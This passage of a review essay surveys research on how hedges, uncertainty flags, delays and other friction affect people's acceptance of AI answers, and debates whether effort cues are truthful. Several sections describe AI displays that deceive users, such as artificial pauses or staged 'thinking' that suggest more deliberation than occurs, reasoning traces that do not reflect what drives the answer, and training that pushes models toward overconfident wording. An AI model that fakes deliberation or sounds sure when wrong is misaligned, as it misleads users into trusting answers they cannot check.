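The paper concludes that hedges based on the model's own uncertainty can do more harm than good, but the evidence for this is incomplete. These hedges were clearly worse than the perfect ones, reducing the acceptance gap by 27 points. The gap was also 11.5 points smaller than with the description alone, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). The experiment therefore shows that people benefit from well-placed hedges, but it doesn't establish that the badly placed ones left them worse off than no hedges.

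The 69% figure also makes the real hedges look more informative than they were. The AI chose the wrong piece about 64% of the time in the experiment, so hedges placed at random would have marked wrong choices almost as often. The model's stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.65 over all the recorded turns but only 0.50 on the turns in this experiment. The flag in the invented example is far more informative, even though only 60% of the flagged answers are wrong, because the assistant is wrong just 20% of the time overall.

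The model's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it hardly changed when similar-looking pieces made errors more common. When the researchers replayed the turns with several such pieces on the board, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. The model often switched to a single look-alike and remained nearly as confident as before. An assistant that confuses two similar housing laws could also remain confident in its answer.

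The description of the piece alone cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points, and it needed no estimate of uncertainty. It let people compare what the AI had done with what they had asked for. An assistant that begins its answer "For a private tenancy in England" gives a tenant in Scotland the same chance to notice a mistake.

### How detailed the marks should be

An assistant can mark its uncertainty about a whole answer, each step or each word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested these options on 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no marks, and the others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step,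 or shading that was darker on less certain words.

Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by similar amounts for right answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the gap between them stayed at about 31 points. Like the invented "thinking" display, the shading made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as verified.

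Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but they reduced checking. The chance that a participant clicked a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the chance that they searched the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. Participants seem to have used the scores in place of outside evidence. They were also less confident in their own final answers, and none of the marks made those answers more accurate.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because each version also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which the estimates were good, so more accurate marks might have helped. But the results are a reason to record whether users still open sources after a display appears. An assistant that marks a doubtful step could also put a link beside it to a source that would settle the doubt.

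### Disclaimers and risk messages

A line such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it needs no estimate of the model's uncertainty. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* compared this line with more detailed messages in a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual line beneath sample conversations about health. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad reply. Some cards were specifically about health, and some participants also read about how language models produce such errors.

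The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear effect. The cards didn't increase people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot, which averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. They weakened people's preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions and for help with impairments, but not for companionship.

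The researchers measured only attitudes, not whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers, and people who weren't being paid would probably skip most of the cards. A general warning also can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If the invented assistant flagged all 100 answers and users accepted 40% of them instead of 80%, they would accept 8 errors instead of 16, but also only 32 right answers instead of 64. Risk messages are better suited to telling people which tasks they shouldn't bring to a chatbot at all.

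### Testing the display on people

A test of the display needs at least three groups. One sees no flags, another sees the flags that the real system produces, and a third sees the same number of flags placed at random. The random flags serve as a control, like placeholder text in a test of visible reasoning. The system's flags should miss errors and mark correct answers as often in the test as in the product, because perfect placement would exaggerate the benefit.

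Making half of the answers wrong gives more data on overreliance, but participants may become more suspicious than ordinary users, who see fewer mistakes. Researchers can check for this by including a smaller group that sees the product's usual error rate. The questions should also come from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual mistakes.

Participants should decide which answer they would act on, not just rate their trust, and should receive a small payment for being right. The questions should be ones they can't easily answer themselves, but they should have their usual sources, because a flag helps most when users have some way to resolve the doubt. Poelitz and colleagues describe earlier work in which confidence scores made people more selective without improving their decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the people using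 it.

Suppose the aim is to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6] ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385.

One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so several judgements from the same person count for less than the same number from different people. If each person judges *m* wrong answers and the correlation between those judgements is *ρ*, each group needs *n*[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]/*m* people. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.20 when they planned their experiment, which gives these numbers:

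| Wrong answers judged by each person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 385 |
| 4 | 154 |
| 8 | 116 |
| 16 | 97 |

By the same calculation, their experiment, with 48 people per group each judging four wrong answers, could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Detecting a ten-point change in the acceptance gap takes roughly 160 people per group if each judges four right and four wrong answers, because the acceptance rates for both kinds of answer are uncertain.

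The researchers should repeat the test with the same people after they have used the display for a few weeks and found some of its mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed in a model affected their acceptance more than the model's stated confidence. Users who find that flagged answers are usually right may start to ignore the flags, and those who rarely see an unflagged mistake may stop checking. The repeat test should therefore mainly measure how many unflagged wrong answers people accept. When the developer changes the model, the threshold needs recalibrating before the test is repeated.

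## Using the wait to make users check the answer

A flag on a doubtful answer does little for a user who doesn't stop to look into it. Designers can try to make people stop by adding friction, most simply a delay that gives them time to think. *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, Neuroscience News' account of an experiment by Tan and colleagues, calls this "positive friction". But few people seem to use a wait this way unprompted, as only five of the experiment's 240 participants reported doing so.

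### When slowness helps judgement

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that faster isn't always better. A word processor should respond at once, but an algorithm that helps someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole might do better to respond slowly. In the experiment, when the response was slower, people used the wait to reflect, and they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. The slower response therefore helped people tell good algorithms from bad ones, which a higher opinion of slow algorithms in general wouldn't explain.

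This can be true even though Efendić and colleagues found that people trust slow algorithms less. Suppose a delay raises acceptance of right answers from 60% to 65% and lowers acceptance of wrong ones from 50% to 30%. If half the answers are wrong, users accept 47.5% of answers instead of 55%. They might well report less trust while judging the answers better.

Someone who waits with the problem in view can form an opinion and then compare it with the algorithm's. Most of Efendić and colleagues' participants only read about a pause, so they had no wait in which to do this.

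### Cognitive forcing

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Such steps are called cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on people receiving AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

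Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. The others met one of three obstacles:

- They had to answer first and could then revise their answer.
- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the screen said "AI is processing the image".

When the AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient, people followed the suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the obstacles. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the obstacles, but people working without any AI chose it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles removed only part of the harm done by bad advice.

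The obstacles also led people to accept fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, roughly 67% instead of 72%. These figures are estimated from averages across all questions, where people picked the right ingredient about equally often with the obstacles (57%) and without them (56%). The gap between how often people accepted correct and incorrect suggestions still grew, from about 8 percentage points to 19.

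The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from one another, but that doesn't show that waiting works as well as answering first. The waiting message was also an effort cue, which could have made the suggestion more convincing and offset some of the benefit of the extra time.

People rated the systems with obstacles as more complex than those without (2.95 vs. 2.64 out of 5). On average, they also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. People handled the AI's mistakes best when using the designs they trusted and liked least.

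Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who don't, splitting the group at the median score on a short questionnaire. Among those who enjoy it, the obstacles cut acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. They warn that obstacles may widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed, since the share who found the right ingredient despite bad advice rose by 21 percentage points in the first group and 17 in the second. Only the first group trusted and liked the systems with obstacles significantly less.

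### Answering first with a language model

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. All participants first answered on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right. One group saw the advice unaltered. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the argument.

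People took longer when the answer was missing, but none of these changes was itself a delay. The changes tended to reduce reliance on bad advice, but highlighting and leaving out the answer also tended to reduce reliance on good advice. In the jar task, none of the changes reliably made people better at choosing between the AI's estimate and their own.

The exception was the disclaimer on the logic questions, which began, "Remember to verify this information". People who saw it followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. This success is surprising for such a general warning, but the result is based on only two questions. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that is always there.

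Their main measure divides the rate at which people adopt good advice by the rate at which they adopt bad advice. This ratio can be misleading on its own because it can rise even when people adopt less good advice. For example, if adoption falls from 60% to 40% for good advice and from 40% to 20% for bad advice, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, while the gap between the two rates stays at 20 points. The disclaimer result doesn't have this problem, because adoption of good advice rose.

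Answering first didn't make people good judges of the AI's advice. They got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. If they had always chosen correctly between the AI's answer and their own, they would have reached 62.1%.

### Waiting compared with working

A fixed delay gives everyone the same amount of time, including people who don't use it. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of thinking. In their experiment, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day working week and then, without AI, judged eight passages on the same subject, half of which were flawed.

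One group wrote essays without AI, and a second had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group began with a tutoring chatbot, which guided them without writing the essay, and could switch to the ordinary one once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A fourth group also began with the tutoring chatbot, but the ordinary one was due to become available after the time someone in the third group had taken to reach that point.

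| When the ordinary chatbot became available | Time spent writing | Time spent judging passages | Essay text copied from the AI | Flaws found and correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 47.2% | 38.3% |
| After a position and an argument | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 27.3% | 44.2% |
| After a matched delay | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 24.5% | 44.7% |

People who first had to write an argument judged the passages faster than either of the other groups in the table, with no loss of accuracy. They weren't reliably better at finding flaws, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The time they saved while checking roughly equalled the extra time they had spent writing.

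The timer often ran out before people had written both a position and an argument. This happened to 38 of the 60 people in the matched group who gained access to the ordinary chatbot before submitting, including 16 who had written nothing.

The last two groups are only loosely comparable. Su and colleagues recruited the matched group separately, and 34 of its 94 members never got the ordinary chatbot before they submitted, 14 of them because of a software fault. The passages were also prepared in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept fewer mistakes in answers to their own questions.

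### Six obstacles in a chatbot

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) shows the drawbacks of friction more clearly in a small experiment. Each of 24 people wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that added friction. One required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long. Another asked for the user's own tentative answer first. Two hid the reply, one until the user held down four keys and the other behind a cover that lifted for 15 seconds at a time. Of the last two, one gave a single sentence per turn and the other replied only with questions.

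All six chatbots increased workload and made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own. Five also helped people remember more of what they had written. The exception was the chatbot that asked for a tentative answer first, perhaps because it then supplied prose that people could adopt. The chatbot that only asked questions improved recall the most, raising the average score from 0.38 to about 0.78 out of 1.

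But all six also took longer, on average, than writing the paragraph without a chatbot, which removes one of the main reasons to use one. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people accepted fewer errors.

### A fast, unreliable assistant and a slow, reliable one

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer more direct evidence that a delay protects people from wrong advice. Seventeen people watched a dark landscape from a simulated drone in virtual reality and decided whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's answer. In some blocks the marker appeared instantly and was right 78% of the time, while in others it appeared after about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

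When the AI was wrong, people made the correct decision 50.2% of the time with the fast assistant and 61.1% with the slow one. When the AI was right, the rates were 87.1% with the fast assistant and 90.3% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance", while delayed advice lets people form their own impression first.

That explanation is plausible, but speed and accuracy changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the delay. People also had only 2.5 seconds to respond, and some may have answered before the slow advice appeared, in which case they couldn't have checked it. The paper also describes its design inconsistently, in one place presenting the blocks as differing in workload instead of in the AI's speed. Its most striking result, that groups of eight reached 100% accuracy despite wrong advice from the slow assistant,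 comes from a simulation that combined individual decisions. A better test would use all four combinations of fast or slow and reliable or unreliable.

### How often people question answers unprompted

In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned 28.7% of checkable answers on average, but some questioned far more. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such answers, users questioned at least 70.6% of them. About 14% of conversations about technical help fell into this group, compared with 5% of those about writing. Adding the same friction for everyone would therefore slow down many people who already question the answers they get.

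The wording of the answer made little difference. After adjustment for topic, model, length and other factors, expressions of uncertainty were associated with a 10% rise in requests for evidence or confirmation, relative to acceptance, and a 4% rise in disputes.

Users who wanted to check an answer often had little to check it against. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Asking the system "are you sure?" also relies on the same system that may have made the mistake.

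### When to add friction, and how much

Friction is most likely to help when a mistake would have serious consequences and the user has something useful to do while waiting. For example, a tenant asking about a deposit may be able to catch an invented clause if told, "While you wait, find the clause on wear and tear in your lease." Watching a spinner for 30 seconds would teach them nothing about deposits. Friction is least useful when people have already thought the problem through. One of Chen and Gero's participants knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, so more questions from the chatbot only got in the way.

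Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest measures only for the few decisions they would improve. Suppose a 30-second wait in the invented assistant lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points and of right answers by 5, roughly as the obstacles did in the meal experiment. The designer can apply the wait to all 100 answers or only to the 20 flagged by a good uncertainty estimate, of which 12 are wrong.

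| Where the wait appears | Waiting time per 100 answers | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Fewer right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 50 minutes | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Flagged answers only | 10 minutes | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The selective wait provides 60% of the protection while taking a fifth of the time and losing a tenth as many right answers. Like any flag, it depends on a good estimate and on users not assuming that a fast answer is guaranteed to be right. Designers should also state on the screen that the pause is there so users can check the answer. Otherwise, users may take it as a sign that the AI is being careful.

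The meal experiment tested only one length of wait, so it can't show which length works best. Chen and Gero considered longer delays before showing each reply but dropped the idea because the delays risked feeling punitive in a quick exchange. It seems better to end the pause when the user has done something relevant, such as writing a one-line answer or opening the source, than when a timer runs out.

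### Signs that users merely endure it

People who see friction as an obstacle look for the easiest way past it. One of Chen and Gero's participants met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. With the timed cover, some became preoccupied with getting the text back, and one said the cover's only use would be "to frustrate". Designers can look for signs of this behavior in their own records, such as filler text, identical first answers to different questions, or users who leave the page during the wait and accept the answer as soon as they return.

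Complaints are a less reliable sign, because in the meal experiment the people who liked the obstacles less were also the ones whose acceptance of wrong advice clearly fell. More follow-up questions don't prove success either, since users may be asking for the missing text back.

The best evidence comes from recording users' answers before they see the AI's, then seeing when they change them. If friction works, the gap between how often users switch to correct AI answers and how often they switch to incorrect ones should be wider with friction than without it. If the task takes longer but the gap stays the same, the friction only makes users wait.

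## Whether effort cues should be truthful

A pause added to give users time to check an answer may also make the assistant seem to be thinking harder than it is. Some writers would let designers adjust response timing for a good purpose, while others reject any staged thinking as deception. Some researchers object to human-like thinking displays even when the model is computing, and others want cues to reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

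### Tuning the timing for a good purpose

In Emir Efendić's experiments, people rated slow algorithmic predictions lower than fast ones. In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, a Maastricht University article for general readers, Efendić points out that algorithms tend to predict more accurately than people, yet people are often reluctant to trust them. Response time is easy to adjust, so Efendić asks why managers shouldn't set it to make staff more trusting. If distrust leads people to reject good advice, a cue that increases their trust should improve their decisions.

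For the systems in those experiments, this would mostly mean answering promptly, which involves no pretence. But if a chatbot's users take a pause as a sign of care, then by the same reasoning, it should delay its answers artificially.

The argument works only if the system is right often enough, given how much harm its mistakes do. Timing that raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally helps only when the system is accurate enough that a flag would not be worthwhile. A well-tested sales forecast might meet that condition, but the timing would keep raising trust after a change in the market made the forecasts worse.

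Tan and colleagues defend slower answers partly as positive friction, and suggest filling a short pause with a question such as "What would you expect the answer to include?" They also suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow down replies, because very fast ones seem shallow. The question might help users judge the answer, but the slower pace only makes the answer look better.

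Tan and colleagues warn that novices may trust slow answers too much while experts remain sceptical, and that even a small artificial wait could be dangerous in healthcare or finance. They write that deliberate pacing "sits uneasily between positive friction and potential deception", and cite a taxonomy of deceptive designs that includes "performative deliberation", in which hesitation or slow pacing makes a system seem to reason more than it does. Users can't detect this because they can't check how long the processing took. Tan and colleagues conclude that a delay from real computation needs little justification, but that designers who use pacing to influence how people interpret an answer should explain it or let users control it.

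Telling users the reason for a pause would affect the two proposals very differently. The message "We've paused so that you can check your lease" should work just as well once users know the reason, but "We've paused so that this answer looks more thoughtful" would probably stop the pause from working. Before running an experiment, designers can ask whether a cue would still work if users understood it. If it wouldn't, its effect depends on a false belief.

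### Elgan's case against staged thinking

In *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) calls deliberate delays unethical. The participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment held a false belief, because the length of the delay was unrelated to the question or the answer. Elgan argues that researchers who discover such a delusion should correct it, not advise companies to exploit it.

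Elgan accepts that software has long used loading animations, and notes that some people-finder sites draw out fake progress bars so that customers feel invested enough to pay for a report. Elgan thinks AI is different because more and more people believe that chatbots are thinking or conscious, which nobody believes of those sites. Companies can then profit from users' emotional attachment. Elgan recommends treating AI as a tool and making its answers as fast as possible.

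Elgan's central objection is sound, but the post overstates the disagreement with the researchers. Its subtitle describes slow responses as a way to increase trust in answers, but the experiment found no detectable change in trust. Elgan credits the researchers with warning about undue trust but omits their call for transparency, which would rule out the hidden delays Elgan objects to.

Instant answers can also create false beliefs. On the French voting site, visitors more often called the same text incorrect when it appeared all at once. Elgan suggests that more random response times might teach people that AI doesn't think as they do. But random delays would also hide real differences, such as the extra computation a reasoning model does on a hard problem.

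Deception doesn't require bad intent. Shi et al. (2025) use "dark patterns" to mean manipulative or deceptive behaviours in language models that undermine users' autonomy, including inadvertent ones, which can come from training data as well as interface design.

Some displays that look staged are real. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) criticises typing animations as simulated reflection, on the grounds that the response is complete before the animation begins. That is true when a finished response is replayed gradually, but not in ordinary streaming, where text appears as the model generates it. The two can look identical to users.

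### When nothing is staged

Although a reasoning trace is real output from the model, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that calling it "thinking" misleads people. The label suggests that the text records the reasons for the answer, as a person's working might. But training typically rewards only the final answer, so nothing guarantees that the steps before it are valid. They cite a trace in which DeepSeek R1 wrote "aha". A person who says this is reporting a sudden insight, but for the model, the only difference at the next step is one more token of input.

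Their best evidence comes from a setting where a program could check every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace recording how the standard search algorithm A* explored it, and the path A* found. The trained models often produced a correct path after an invalid trace.

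The researchers then trained other models on traces swapped between mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the maze being solved. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. This suggests the models benefited from a consistent pattern, whatever the steps meant. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy without reliably making the traces more valid.

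Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a model that was trained on complex mazes and then failed on open grids with no walls between start and goal. It often wrote extremely long traces for these trivial problems, so a user who took length as a sign of careful work would have been wrong. But trace length might still help predict errors, and this result doesn't rule that out.

In their experiments, they also found that R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training other models but that people rated them the least interpretable. They recommend that developers stop making traces look human and that users base their trust on checking the solution itself.

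The maze models were far smaller than commercial ones and never learned ordinary language, so their traces may be a poor guide to a chatbot's. The "aha" argument is also weaker than it looks. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying a computation's state from one step to the next. If so, one added token could have a large effect, although its English meaning may not reveal what it does.

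Evidence of harm to users is even thinner. In the figures from the experiment by Palod and colleagues, traces made almost no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers, although Kambhampati and colleagues cite the experiment as showing an increase. The case against the word "thinking" therefore depends mainly on what traces are. Developers could easily test the word's effect on users by changing the label on the pane.

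### Learning from how people convey doubt

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that assistants should express uncertainty according to the norms of human conversation, though they don't want models to seem more human in general. They think people will inevitably treat a conversational system somewhat like a person, so its expressions of doubt should deserve the trust people place in them.

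Individual speakers tend to use words such as "probably" consistently, which lets listeners learn how much certainty each speaker means by them. Ulmer and colleagues found no such consistency in six commercial models. They asked each model the same 250 trivia questions in several imagined settings, including an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation and a citizen addressing a monarch. The setting changed whether the models expressed uncertainty in words, in numbers or not at all, and how well those expressions matched the models' accuracy. In some settings a model's confident and doubtful wording separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, while in others the model sounded more confident when it was wrong.

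Some researchers propose expressing an AI's uncertainty in the same words for similar degrees of confidence, adapting the wording to the user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, and explaining the reason for the doubt. They note that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and that an exact percentage can make a rough estimate look precise.

Designers would have to imitate human hedging selectively. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people also hedge to be polite, to defer to someone powerful or to avoid blame, so a model that copied every kind of hedging would often hedge without being in doubt. Selective imitation conflicts less with Kambhampati and colleagues' position than the word "anthropomimetic" suggests, because an assistant could hide its trace and still state its doubt in words.

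### Three standards for a cue

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes a cue truthful. One is that the cue reports real activity, which engineers can check by reading the software. Another is that it doesn't invite a false belief, and to check this researchers have to ask users what they think the cue means. A third is that it helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, which only a test with answers known to be right or wrong can show.

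| Cue | Reports real activity | Avoids a false belief | Helps users judge answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial delay before every answer | No | No, if users think the model is working | Not by itself |
| Progress display during real computation | Yes | No, if users take it as proof of quality | Not if every answer has one |
| Accurate timer, where slow answers are more often wrong | Yes | No, if users take slowness as care | Only if users take slowness as doubt |
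| Pause with the message "Check your lease while you wait" | Yes | Yes | If users do the check |
| Synthetic "um" before a doubtful figure | No | Partly, since only the doubt is real | If the estimate of doubt is good |
| Hedge based on an uncertainty estimate | Yes | If users interpret the words correctly | If the estimate is good |

An accurate display of an assistant's work can still mislead users about its answer. Suppose an assistant searches twelve legal websites and correctly lists each one as it goes. A tenant who concludes from the list that the answer must be right is mistaken, because all twelve sites may describe another country's law.

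The synthetic "um" has the opposite problem. It suggests that the voice is searching for a word when it isn't. But if software inserts it only before figures that are likely to be wrong, it could lead listeners to doubt those figures. A spoken "I'm not sure about this number" would give the same warning without the pretence, so there is little reason to use the "um".

No effort cue can prevent every false belief, but designers can compare a cue with a realistic alternative by checking how many users draw a wrong conclusion from each version and whether they act on it. The comparison should include a version with no cue, since users draw conclusions from an instant answer too.

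### Objections to cues that track uncertainty

A hedge can mislead even when it accurately reports the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, because that estimate may be bad. In the puzzle experiment, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty helped people much less than perfectly placed ones. The role-playing results also show that a model's calibration can change with the conversation. Developers can reduce the problem by testing the estimate in the settings where people will use the product, and by leaving out the cue where it does no better than one placed at random. Rough wording also suits a rough estimate, since "probably" implies less precision than "73%".

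Companies have a commercial reason to avoid hedges, because hedges put people off right answers as well as wrong ones. In reply, Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they prove to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient. An assistant that admits doubt might likewise keep its users' trust for longer. But this depends on users discovering the mistakes. A tenant who gives up a deposit on bad advice may never find out that the advice was wrong, in which case the overconfident assistant loses no trust.

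Other users will ignore the warning, and those who ignore it completely are no worse off for having seen it. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that people know chatbots invent things but check answers closely only when the stakes are high. That is a sensible use of limited attention if people recognise which mistakes would be serious. The evidence suggests showing cues only for answers that are both doubtful and consequential, and telling users what to check.

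Training can also push a model to sound sure of itself. Developers often train with a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which reward models gave hedged statements negative scores, so a model trained on those scores would learn to avoid hedging. But another study they cite found that such training made the confidence percentages models state better calibrated, even though it made token probabilities less calibrated.

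Developers can counter this pressure by rewarding a model when its confidence matches its correctness, as some of the training methods in the survey do. The model then gets no reward for sounding sure when it is wrong. This training requires questions whose answers someone can verify, so it is easier to apply to trivia than to advice about a lease.

### What the law and company documents require

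The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, but only for high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or by courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee such a system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or reverse it. A display that made weak recommendations look well considered could make these requirements harder to meet.

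These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated in October 2026).

Even when the duties apply, awareness may do little, given the earlier finding that instructions and training can't prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias.

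Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" whose aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, including in systems that aren't high-risk (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if significant harm is reasonably likely.

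The ban would almost certainly not cover an artificial delay in a slogan generator, because the delay is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. A medical assistant that displayed "Checking clinical guidelines" without checking any would come closer to being banned, especially if the message led people to take a wrong dose. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the ban requires case-by-case assessment and that the Commission's guidelines on it are non-binding.

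The companies' own documents deal more directly with uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 statement of how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should be calibrated and transparent about its confidence and reasoning. The reasoning may be exploratory but should reflect what actually drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says its models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The 2025 versions rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

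These documents state what the companies want, and only tests can show how closely the models comply. They also concern what the model writes, while the pace and the waiting display are controlled by the app. A company could train a model to hedge exactly as its document specifies and still delay every answer by nine seconds.
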